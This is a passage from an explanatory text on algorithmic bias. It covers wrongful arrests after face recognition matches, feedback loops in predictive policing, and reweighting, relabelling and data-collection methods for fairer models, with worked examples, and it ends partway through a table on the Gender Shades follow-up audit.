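A false face recognition match can lead to a wrongful arrest when police fail to check it. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to his lawsuit, the department's own policy is to use a match only as a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let the case against the detective proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition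 Match Proceed* (2026)). AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* describes officers across the United States who also relied on matches without independent evidence.

The consequences of a wrongful arrest can last for years. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children. She spent about six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes how a Ms Williams lost her job because of her arrest and was still trying to recover five years later.

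The American Civil Liberties Union counted 15 known wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by June 2026, including that of Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman arrested over a crime in a city he had never visited (ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine documented cases as of March 2026 and describes such errors as "as much human as machine". Both counts include only cases that became public, and nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many searches police run.

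Most of the known victims are black, although Dillon is white. Biased software could explain this pattern, but so could the choice of whom police search for, or whose photographs are in the databases. Better training data would address only the bias in the software.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Some harms are hard to see in any single case. A patient could not have told from one score that the health-care algorithm underrated black patients' needs. An applicant rejected by one employer may not know that the next employer uses the same software, a concern behind the lawsuit against the hiring-software company Workday. Predictive policing raises a further problem. The software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and those decisions affect the data it is later trained on.

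In a hypothetical city, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. Police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South, because they used to patrol North more. Each day the city sends out 10 patrols, and each patrol records one crime wherever it goes. If software sends every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, all 10 go to North on the first day. The record becomes 70 to 40, so all 10 go there again the next day. After ten days the record is 160 to 40 because no patrols have gone to South, where there is just as much crime.

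The table shows North's share of all recorded crime under this rule and two gentler ones.

| After | All patrols go to the district with more recorded crime | Patrols are split in proportion to recorded crime | Split in proportion, with corrected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 day | 64% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 days | 69% | 60% | 59% |
| 10 days | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 100 days | 96% | 60% | 52% |

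Splitting patrols in proportion to the records stops the gap from growing but never corrects it, even though the districts have the same crime rate. The rule does worse when crime rates differ. Suppose the records start out equal, but a patrol finds two crimes a day in North and one in South. North should get about two-thirds of the patrols. Instead, its share keeps rising, passes 90% after about 240 days and approaches 100%.

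Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) proved this general result in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, officers draw coloured balls from an urn to choose a district and add a ball of the same colour when they find a crime. They also proposed the correction in the last column, in which the police add each new record to the training data only with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the other district. On the first day, North's six discoveries count as 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 and South's four count as 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, so the new data correctly show equal crime. The old imbalance then fades as new records accumulate.

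In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied a published version of PredPol, a commercial policing algorithm, to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated from a national health survey that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had recorded drug crimes mostly in poorer areas with few white residents. The algorithm would have sent police back to those areas and targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people. When Lum and Isaac assumed that patrols would find 20% more crime wherever they went, the algorithm predicted an even higher likelihood of crime in the places it had already chosen.

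This was also a simulation, since Oakland's police did not patrol according to the results. Drug crime is an extreme case because police find most of it themselves. Victims report burglaries and car thefts regardless of where police patrol, and Ensign and colleagues found that such reports weaken the feedback loop but do not always remove it.

There is little direct field evidence on bias in predictive policing. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018), two of whom co-founded PredPol, analysed a Los Angeles trial in which police used patrol maps drawn by either an algorithm or human analysts, chosen at random each day. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. This suggests the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts, but both worked from police records and could have shared a bias. The trial didn't test whether repeatedly retraining the algorithm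 would make any bias worse.

### People who adopt an AI's bias

Organisations often have a person make the final decision to guard against a biased model, but experiments suggest that this protection can be weak. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job with the help of a simulated AI. Participants picked three candidates from each set of five résumés. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two of another race, and the fifth was unqualified.

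In an online study of hypothetical hiring decisions, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured candidates of one race, whether white or non-white, participants did too, choosing them up to 90% of the time when the advice was most biased. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes by 13%. Recruiters who have to work with the person they hire might be more careful, but the study shows that people who choose fairly on their own can stop doing so when an AI gives them biased advice.

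*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models' answers to workplace questions, recommends that employers evaluate a model before taking its advice. The models it tested uniformly favoured using AI in hiring, so an employer shouldn't rely on a model to decide whether to hire with AI.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found that a small human bias can grow as it passes through a model. They asked people whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. People answered "sad" 53% of the time, although the sets were evenly balanced. A model trained on their answers answered "sad" 65% of the time, and new participants who saw its answers became more inclined to answer "sad" themselves. The researchers found no such drift when participants saw other people's answers instead. In a related task,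 though, an accurate model made participants more accurate.

The same study measured a representational harm. The image generator Stable Diffusion, asked for pictures of a financial manager, drew white men 85% of the time, although fewer than half of American financial managers are men. Participants chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They picked the white man about 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. The experiment didn't test whether this shift affects people's jobs or how long it lasts. But a shift of six percentage points after a brief exposure could matter if millions of people see such pictures regularly.

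### When the algorithm discriminates less

None of these cases shows that people would have decided more fairly without a model. Some studies of lending and bail have found that algorithms discriminate less than the people they replace, although each study makes a different comparison.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues compared the interest rates that American lenders charge on mortgages that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee against default. Because lenders don't bear the risk of default on these loans, that risk can't justify charging one group more. Their 2019 working paper, *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that black and Latino borrowers paid 0.079 percentage points more than others to buy a home, or about $237 a year on a $300,000 loan. Online lenders that relied on algorithms also charged them more, but the gap was about 40%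 smaller. People often quote the 40% figure, but the version published in 2022 found similar gaps at online and other lenders for these guaranteed loans, and a smaller gap at online lenders only for some loans with a different kind of government insurance.

*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) compares the same banks before and after they automated their processing of emergency loans to small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. After automating, the banks lent more to black-owned firms, which is good evidence that removing human discretion can help. However, the loans carried no credit risk for the banks because the US government guaranteed them, so the result is weaker evidence about models that predict who will repay.

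In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on hundreds of thousands of New York City bail cases and simulated letting it decide which defendants to jail before trial. Compared with the judges, the model could have reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates. When they also required that black and Hispanic defendants make up no larger a share of those jailed than under the judges, the model still reduced missed dates by more than a fifth.

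A model can beat judges on this comparison and still treat equally risky people differently. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, also used New York data and built a model without race as an input. The model recommended release for white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In a separate study, the same researchers attributed about two-thirds of the racial gap in the judges' own release rates to unequal treatment of similar defendants.

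Real judges also don't follow a model exactly. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges often departed from the recommendations, partly to be lenient to young defendants. Neither imprisonment nor reoffending fell detectably, and racial disparities grew in the courts that appeared to use the scores most. Gains found in a simulation may therefore not occur in real courts.

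An improvement on average can still leave some people worse off. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 120 of every 1,000 honest claimants in a disadvantaged group, and a new model wrongly flags only 80. If the caseworkers would have left 50 of those 80 alone, switching to the model spares 90 people and harms 50 others. The change may well be worth making. But if officials stop benefits as soon as the model flags someone, and nobody will explain why, each of those 50 people could lose their home.

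## Reweighting and relabelling existing data

Developers can try to correct a biased model by changing its training data, its training procedure, or its outputs. The argument for starting with the data is that a model learns much of its bias from it. Kamiran and Calders (2011) reasoned in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* that a model trained on data free of discrimination will probably discriminate less.

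Working on the data also has practical advantages, since almost any kind of model can learn from a corrected dataset and several teams can reuse it. Training procedures with fairness built in can be more effective, according to *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023). But many suit only one type of model, and using them requires access to the training process. An employer may want to keep its algorithm secret, so Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed testing and repairing the data it uses instead.

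Correcting outputs, for example with a lower threshold for women, means using each new applicant's sex in the decision, which can amount to disparate treatment. Kamiran and Calders' methods need the protected characteristic only during training. Even this can be difficult, because organisations often don't record the characteristic. Waller and colleagues attribute this partly to misconceptions about what the law allows.

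### Relabelling

Suppose 50 men and 50 women applied for a job, and the managers hired 30 of the men (60%) and 15 of the women (30%). Relabelling closes this 30-point gap in the data by changing some of the recorded hiring decisions.

Kamiran and Calders, who call the method "massaging", start by training an ordinary model on the uncorrected file and using it to score every applicant. They then change the labels of the highest-scoring rejected women to "hired", and those of the same number of the lowest-scoring hired men to "rejected". These people are closest to the borderline, so changing their labels should disturb the rest of what the model learns as little as possible. The number of changes needed in each group is:

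M = gap × women × men / all applicants = 0.30 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 7.5

This rounds up to 8. The corrected file then has 22 hired men (44%) and 23 hired women (46%), so women now have a slightly higher hiring rate.

Kamiran and Calders concede that the method is "rather intrusive", since the file now contains 16 labels that contradict what happened. When researchers repaired the health-care algorithm, they had a better measure of illness to use as the new label. There is no such measure here, and a model trained on the biased records chooses whose labels to change. If the managers undervalued experience in charities, for example, women with that experience would get low scores and keep their "rejected" labels.

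### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting leaves every label as it is and makes some examples count for more than others. Each combination of group and label gets its own weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of the file that the combination would make up if hiring were unrelated to sex, and the bottom is the share it actually makes up. Half the applicants are men and the managers hired 45% of all applicants, so hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the file if sex made no difference. They make up 30%, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

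| | Number | Share if unrelated | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 30 | 22.5% | 30% | 0.75 | 22.5 |
| Rejected men | 20 | 27.5% | 20% | 1.375 | 27.5 |
| Hired women | 15 | 22.5% | 15% | 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Rejected women | 35 | 27.5% | 35% | 0.786 | 27.5 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 22.5 / 50 = 45% for both sexes. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total of its errors, each multiplied by the example's weight. A mistake about a hired woman therefore counts twice as much as the same mistake about a hired man.

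Some learning algorithms can't use weights. Resampling has a similar effect by copying some hired women and rejected men, and dropping some hired men and rejected women, until the four counts are close to those in the last column. Uniform sampling randomly chooses whom to copy or drop. Preferential sampling, like relabelling, chooses the people closest to the borderline.

Kamiran and Calders tried these methods on census records of 48,842 Americans, training models to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. In the predictions of a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, the gap was 16.5 points. Deleting sex from the data barely changed the gap, which was then 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%.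 That loss is larger than it looks, because predicting a low income for everyone would be right 76.3% of the time. Reweighting kept accuracy high, but relabelling and preferential sampling generally offered a better trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable when the test labels contain the gap that the developer is trying to remove. For a model that reproduces the labels perfectly, Kamiran and Calders proved that closing the gap while selecting the same total number of people costs at least:

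loss of accuracy = 2 × (share of men) × (share of women) × gap

In the hiring example this is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 15 percentage points, corresponding to the 7.5 men and 7.5 women whose outcomes would have to change. But those changes are mistakes only if the managers were right about those people.

### Why equal data need not produce an equal model

Reweighting equalises the hiring rates in the training data, but the model may still recommend one group more often. Dividing the same 100 applicants by experience shows why.

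| | Men hired | Women hired | Share hired | Share hired after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 24 of 30 | 9 of 15 | 73% | 71% |
| Inexperienced | 6 of 20 | 6 of 35 | 22% | 24% |

A model that uses only experience will give experienced applicants a score of 0.71 and the others 0.24. If the employer recommends everyone above 0.5, it will recommend 30 of the 50 men and 15 of the 50 women. The managers produced the same rates, and so would the model without reweighting. The weights removed the overall link between sex and hiring, but left the link between experience and hiring almost unchanged. Since more men have experience, the employer will still recommend more men.

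That may be acceptable if the job requires experience. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a car insurer that refuses more men than women because more men have had several accidents. They consider this kind of gap acceptable, but their formula treats all of it as discrimination to be removed. They left for future work a version that accounts for legitimate reasons.

Another problem is that the weights depend on the particular people in the file. If chance had produced 12 or 18 hired women instead of 15, their weight would have been 1.75 or 1.33 instead of 1.5. The problem grows when a developer corrects for several characteristics. Sex alone requires four weights, but sex combined with two racial groups requires eight, some of which may be based on only a handful of people.

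In *Debiasing classifiers* (2020), Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues found that such problems are common in practice. They ran nine experiments with three correction methods, including reweighting, and tested the resulting models on data they hadn't used in training. The methods generally failed to achieve perfect fairness on the new data, the results varied widely, and some models became less fair than they were without correction. Partial correction sometimes gave a fairer result on new data than full correction. They also adapted reweighting to aim for equal false negative rates instead of equal selection rates, but showed that no single set of weights can exactly equalise both false negative and false positive rates, because each requires different weights.

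A developer therefore can't assume that reweighting has worked just because the arithmetic on the training file is correct. Test results are also hard to generalize, since Waller and colleagues warn that they change with the dataset, the model and the measure of fairness. Amsterdam used reweighting for a live welfare model, which was a harder test.

### Repairing the other features

Feldman and colleagues propose keeping the labels and changing the other features until they no longer reveal which group a person belongs to. For a numerical feature such as a test score, the repair keeps each person's rank within their own group but gives both groups the same distribution of scores. If the median man scored 60 and the median woman 70, both would get 65. The highest-scoring woman would still rank above the other women, so the scores would keep much of their useful information.

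They also offer a way to check whether a dataset needs repair. Any decision that affects groups unequally is itself a clue to a person's group. In the hiring example, someone who guessed that every hired applicant was a man and every rejected one a woman would be wrong about 40% of the men and 30% of the women. The average of the two is 35%, whereas tossing a coin would give 50%. Feldman and colleagues proved that if a decision fails the four-fifths rule and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, guessing in this way has an average error of at most:

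1/2 − β/8

With β = 0.30, the limit is 46.25%. If the best predictor of sex has an average error above this limit, no algorithm using the same features can select 30% of the women and fail the rule. An auditor can therefore clear a dataset without seeing the employer's algorithm. But the test is much less useful for highly selective jobs. If the employer picks only 2% of women, the limit is 49.75%, which is very hard to distinguish from the 50% error of a coin toss.

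If the women in the example scored higher because they were better at the job, the repair would hide a real difference by lowering their scores and raising the men's. A partial repair changes the scores less, so it keeps more of the information but also more of the inequality. An employer would also have to adjust each new applicant's score according to their sex, so this method lacks the legal advantage of using sex only in training. Developers of language models make a related change when they rewrite sentences in the training text.

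### What happens when the labels are right

Reweighting pulls groups towards equal selection rates whether or not their true base rates are equal. Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect of this when base rates differ, using simulated patients so that they knew who was ill and every label was correct.

They set up six conditions by varying group A's share of the patients (20% or 50%) and its base rate (about 7%, 10% or 13.5%). Group B's base rate was always 10%. For each condition they generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 patients. In each dataset, they used 7,000 patients to train the models and the other 3,000 to test them. They trained six types of classifier, from logistic regression (a standard statistical model) to a small neural network, with and without Kamiran and Calders' weights.

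When the base rates were equal, reweighting made almost no difference. When they differed, it roughly halved the gap in selection rates and usually narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but it also increased the number of missed cases in the group with more illness. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

| Size of the group with more illness | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Share of the narrowing due to this rise |
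|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of patients | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% of patients | 3.6 or 5.3 points | 48 or 53 | 42% |
| 80% of patients | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

In the first row, the gap between the groups' false negative rates shrank from 10.3 to 2.1 points. About three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more ill people in the smaller group, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. A report that gave only the gap would have shown a large improvement. The smaller group's rate rose by between 3.9 and 6.2 points for all six classifiers.

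Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in every case. In a population of 10,000, the smaller group has 2,000 members, so 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members is about 16 people. The larger group's false negative rate fell by about 2 points, so the model correctly identified about 17 more of that group's 800 ill members. The two changes affect different people but almost cancel out in the total number of missed cases.

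The smaller group bears more of the cost because the overall base rate is closer to that of the larger group. For a logistic regression that includes group as an input, reweighting shifts the log-odds of every prediction for a group by:

ln[P / (1 − P)] − ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here P is the overall base rate and p is the group's own. If a group making up 20% of patients has a base rate of 13.5% and the rest have a base rate of 10%, the overall rate is 10.7% and the shift for the smaller group is −0.26. This multiplies each member's odds of being ill by about 0.77. A patient in that group whose true risk is 55% gets a prediction of about 48%, so a model that flags people above 50% misses that patient. If the larger group has the higher base rate instead, its shift is only −0.07.

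Reweighting lowered the false negative rate for smaller groups with less illness by 11.2 points, while raising the larger group's by 2.0. But applying the method automatically can do harm. When the smaller group had more illness, the false negative rates of one classifier in the study, a decision tree, differed by only 0.3 points between the groups before reweighting. Afterwards, the smaller group's rate was 4.3 points higher than the larger group's.

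The simulations leave out much of what makes real data difficult. The other features were unrelated to group, so there were no proxies, and the researchers tried only one threshold. The harm could be much larger or smaller in a real hospital. But its direction follows from the formula, so a developer should compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting, as Ionescu and colleagues recommend. They suggest that a separate threshold for each group may work better if the aim is to miss the same share of ill people in each.

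They also caution that the harm depends on the labels being right. For example, women from ethnic minorities in the United States are less likely to be screened or treated for postpartum depression, so medical records may undercount their cases. If the undercount makes a group look healthier than it is, reweighting raises the group's predicted risk and may correct an error instead of causing one.

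### When correcting the labels makes a model more accurate

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) give conditions under which a correction of this kind leads to the most accurate possible model. They assume that two groups have the same true base rate, that the best possible model would be equally accurate for both, and that prejudice has changed a fixed share of one group's positive labels to negative at random.

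Suppose that 60% of male applicants and 60% of female applicants are suitable for a job. The managers hire every suitable man but only half of the suitable women, so the hiring rates are again 60% for men and 30% for women. The table shows 300 female applicants, grouped by the strength of their applications.

| | Strong applications | Weak applications |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 200 | 100 |
| Suitable for the job | 160 | 20 |
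| Hired | 80 | 10 |
| Share hired | 40% | 10% |
| Share hired, with each hire counting 3.5 times | 70% | 28% |

A model trained on the uncorrected records scores strong female applicants at 0.40 and weak ones at 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5 it rejects them all and is right about only the 120 unsuitable women, or 40%. Blum and Stangl's method increases the weight of hired women until the women's weighted hiring rate matches the men's:

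Z = [1 − p(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − p)]

p is the men's hiring rate, and v is the share of suitable women whom the managers wrongly rejected. With p = 0.6 and v = 0.5, Z is 3.5. The model now accepts the women with strong applications and rejects the others, so it classifies 160 + 80 = 240 of the 300 women correctly, or 80%. Kamiran and Calders' weights would lead to the same decisions in this example.

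Testing the two models against the managers' labels would lead to the opposite conclusion. The uncorrected model agrees with the managers on 210 of the 300 women (70%), and the corrected one on only 170 (57%). A fall in measured accuracy after de-biasing is therefore not always a real loss of accuracy, and a developer with only biased labels can't tell how much of it is.

Reweighting can also fail when the data has both biased labels and missing people. In one of Blum and Stangl's examples, a quarter of each group is suitable, so 100 out of 400 women would be. If two-thirds of the 300 unsuitable women never enter the file and the managers reject half of the suitable ones, the file contains 50 hired women and 150 rejected ones. Their hiring rate is 25%, the same as the men's, so the formula gives everyone a weight of 1 and corrects nothing, even though half of the suitable women have the wrong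 label.

A different remedy can work in this situation. Blum and Stangl train the model under the condition that its false negative rate, calculated from the biased data, is the same for both groups. A model could then reject every woman only if it also rejected every man, which would cause many errors. They proved that this recovers the best model if, for example, women are at most a quarter of the population and the best model is wrong about fewer than a third of people. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other kinds of data and models, provided that the best model is itself fair and the bias stays within certain limits. This remedy changes the training procedure, so it lacks some of the practical advantages of correcting the data.

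All of this assumes that the true base rates are equal. Hiring rates of 60% for men and 30% for women could mean that managers rejected half of the suitable women, that fewer women were suitable, or some of each. The data look the same in each case, but the right weight for a hired woman could be anything from 1 to 3.5. To choose a weight, a developer needs other evidence, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used to judge whether drug arrests reflected drug use.

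### Why the measures conflict

When base rates differ, as they did in the COMPAS dispute, the measures of fairness conflict because of a simple relationship between the error rates. If a group has N members and a base rate of p, the number of true positives is N × p × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of false positives is the number of true positives times FDR / (1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate. Dividing this by the N × (1 − p) people who don't have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

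FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If two groups have different values of p but the same FDR and FNR, their false positive rates must differ, as long as the model makes any false positives.

| | False positive rate if the base rate is 60% | False positive rate if the base rate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
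| FDR and FNR are both 20% | 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 30% | 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% |
| FDR and FNR are both 10% | 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 15% | 1 × 0.111 × 0.9 = 10% |

A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate in the first row to 30% while keeping its false negative rate at 20%. But the group's false discovery rate would then rise to 27%, giving employers more reason to doubt recommendations of people from that group.

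*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, proves a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions: a given score should mean the same probability of the outcome in every group, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in every group, and people who don't have it should also get the same average score in every group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the algorithm with a human judge doesn't avoid the conflict.

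Demographic parity adds a further conflict because it requires equal selection rates, which even a perfect model can't provide when base rates differ. A group's selection rate is p × (1 − FNR) / (1 − FDR), which comes to 60% and 50% for the two groups in both rows of the table. A perfect model would also select 60% and 50%.

A system can still be made fairer, even though these results rule out equalising all the measures at once. Moving from the first row of the table to the second halves every error rate for both groups and shrinks the gap in false positive rates from 10 points to 5. Better features or labels might make that possible. A developer can also equalise the measure that matters most for a particular use and accept differences in the others. If the base rates differ only because the recorded labels are biased, correcting the labels can remove the conflict between the measures.

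### Tuning the weights

Kamiran and Calders' formula calculates weights only from the number of people in each group with each label, so the weights are the same whichever model will learn from the data and whichever measure of fairness the developer cares about. Developers can instead try many sets of weights and keep those that work best.

In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025), Saini, Hernandez and colleagues compared this approach with the fixed formula and with equal weights. Their genetic algorithm starts with random sets of weights, keeps the most successful, and combines and alters them to produce the next generation. They tested the three methods on 11 datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. They randomly split each dataset into training and test data 20 times, and trained 1,000 models with each method on each split. They judged each method by the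 range and quality of the trade-offs it offered between predictive performance and fairness.

The benefit of tuning depended on what the researchers were trying to improve. The last column counts the datasets on which tuned weights were significantly better than both alternatives.

| Measure of performance | Measure of fairness | Datasets won by tuned weights, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Demographic parity | 10 |
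| AUC | Demographic parity | 7 |
| AUC | False negative rates | 5 |
| Accuracy | False negative rates | 2 |

Across all the datasets combined, the fixed formula was not significantly better than equal weights on either measure of fairness. This is a poor result for such a widely used method, but the comparison favoured tuning. The genetic algorithm could try up to 1,000 sets of weights on each split. The formula gave only one set, so the 1,000 models trained with it differed only by chance. The researchers also used the test results to pick the best trade-offs. A developer who had to choose the weights before seeing those results would probably gain less from tuning. Tuning also takes far more computing time, since every set of weights requires training the model again.

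Demographic parity may have been the easiest target because a model can meet it without helping anyone. Saini and colleagues give an example with two people in Group A and four in Group B. At first the model accepts nobody from A and three people from B, a gap of 75 percentage points in acceptance rates. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody from A and only one person from B, which reduces the gap to 25 points. The model is right about four of the six people both times, but one of the two people from B it now rejects deserved to be accepted.

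## Collecting more representative data

Reweighting changes how much each existing example counts, but it adds no information about people who are missing from the dataset. If a training set has 20 photographs of older black women, counting each one fifty times still leaves only 20 faces to learn from. Collecting more examples can fill this gap, often without making the model worse for anyone else. But new data reduce only some kinds of error, and people have to supply the data.

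### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error rate into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size.

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the available features. If two borrowers have identical records and only one repays, a rule that uses only those records must be wrong about the other. Bias, in this narrow technical sense, is the error that arises when the typical prediction of the retrained models differs from that of the best rule, usually because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that arises when a single model departs from the typical prediction because of the particular people in its sample. With N, B and V for the three parts, the gap between two groups is:

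gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Here is an invented example:

| Part of the error | Men | Women | Gap | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 8% | 2 points | More informative features |
| Bias | 2% | 4% | 2 points | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 4% | 10% | 6 points | More examples |
| Total | 12% | 22% | 10 points | |

More records of women could remove most of this gap, but some of it would remain however many the developer collected. (Random variation sometimes turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and the full formula subtracts those cases.)

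Chen and colleagues tested this on the census data that Kamiran and Calders had used, again predicting who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. Their fitted curves suggested that unlimited data of the same kind would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The false negative gap was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, a more detailed job category would help more than data on more people.

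A group's size also does not reliably predict its error rate. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes, the error rate was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3.4% of the patients, compared with 70.8% for white patients.

A developer can estimate variance by retraining the model on random subsets of the data, but noise and bias are hard to separate because nobody knows the best possible rule. The method also assumes that the recorded labels are correct.

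### How quickly the benefit shrinks

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe how a group's error falls as a dataset grows:

error ≈ σ²/nᵖ + τ²/N^q + δ

Here n is the number of examples from the group and N is the number from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group's own data grow, and the second shrinks as the total across all groups grows. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The other constants depend on the task, and the researchers estimated them by training models on subsets of different sizes.

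In one experiment, a model had to decide whether the subject of a photograph travels by air or by land. The photographs fell into two groups, animals (birds and horses) and vehicles (planes and cars). The fitted error for animals was about 3.61/n^0.47 + 0.001, where n is the number of animal photographs in the training data. Adding photographs of vehicles did almost nothing to reduce that error. The values in the table are calculated from this formula.

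| Photographs of animals | Error on animals |
|---|---|
| 500 | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 10.2% |
| 4,000 | 7.4% |
| 8,000 | 5.4% |

Each doubling removes a little over a quarter of the remaining error. The first 500 extra photographs lower the error by 5.4 percentage points and the last 4,000 by only 2, so each photograph in the first batch reduces it about 20 times as much as one in the last.

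For this reason, even a developer who cares only about overall accuracy should usually over-represent small groups. Suppose one of two groups is 10% of the population, both are equally hard to learn about, and p is 0.5. By Rolf and colleagues' formula, the smaller group should then make up 0.1^(2/3) / (0.1^(2/3) + 0.9^(2/3)), or about 19%, of the training data. Rolf and colleagues also tried reweighting, which helped most when a group was almost absent, but helped less than starting with a well-composed dataset.

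Such curves are less reliable for planning a new dataset. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used each to recommend what share of a new dataset should come from one genre. For a new dataset of 40,000 reviews, the recommendations ranged from almost none to 82%.

### When more data makes no difference, or does harm

Adding more examples of a group to the training data doesn't always make a model more accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained models that had already learned a task, such as finding fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They retrained each model on 11 datasets of the same size, in which a chosen group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether the retraining data included only older patients or none. However, a model that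 classified skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when the retraining data included none from that source.

How distinctly the model represented the groups internally was a better predictor of whether more examples would help than a group's rarity in the original data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which was reliable. If a model processes older and younger patients' X-rays in almost the same way, what it learns from one group carries over to the other. Jones and Glocker's mislabelling experiment showed a similar pattern, in which bad labels did more damage when a model could easily tell the groups apart.

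A developer can measure this separation before paying for new data. However, the original training data were a random sample that included all the groups, so the experiment shows that adding more data from a group can be pointless, but not that leaving the group out from the start is safe.

Adding data can reduce a model's accuracy. Rolf and colleagues trained a model to detect skin cancer using images from several medical studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all 7,401 showed harmless lesions. When they dropped that study, the model's AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

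### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

Face analysis offers the best-known case of a group's error rate falling sharply after researchers exposed it. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard test set of faces and 86.2% of another. A program that misclassified 1% of lighter-skinned people and 30% of darker-skinned people would still be 95% accurate on the second set.

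Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test how well commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++, classified faces as male or female. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but all three did far worse on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the test and added two companies in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

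| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Follow-up audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
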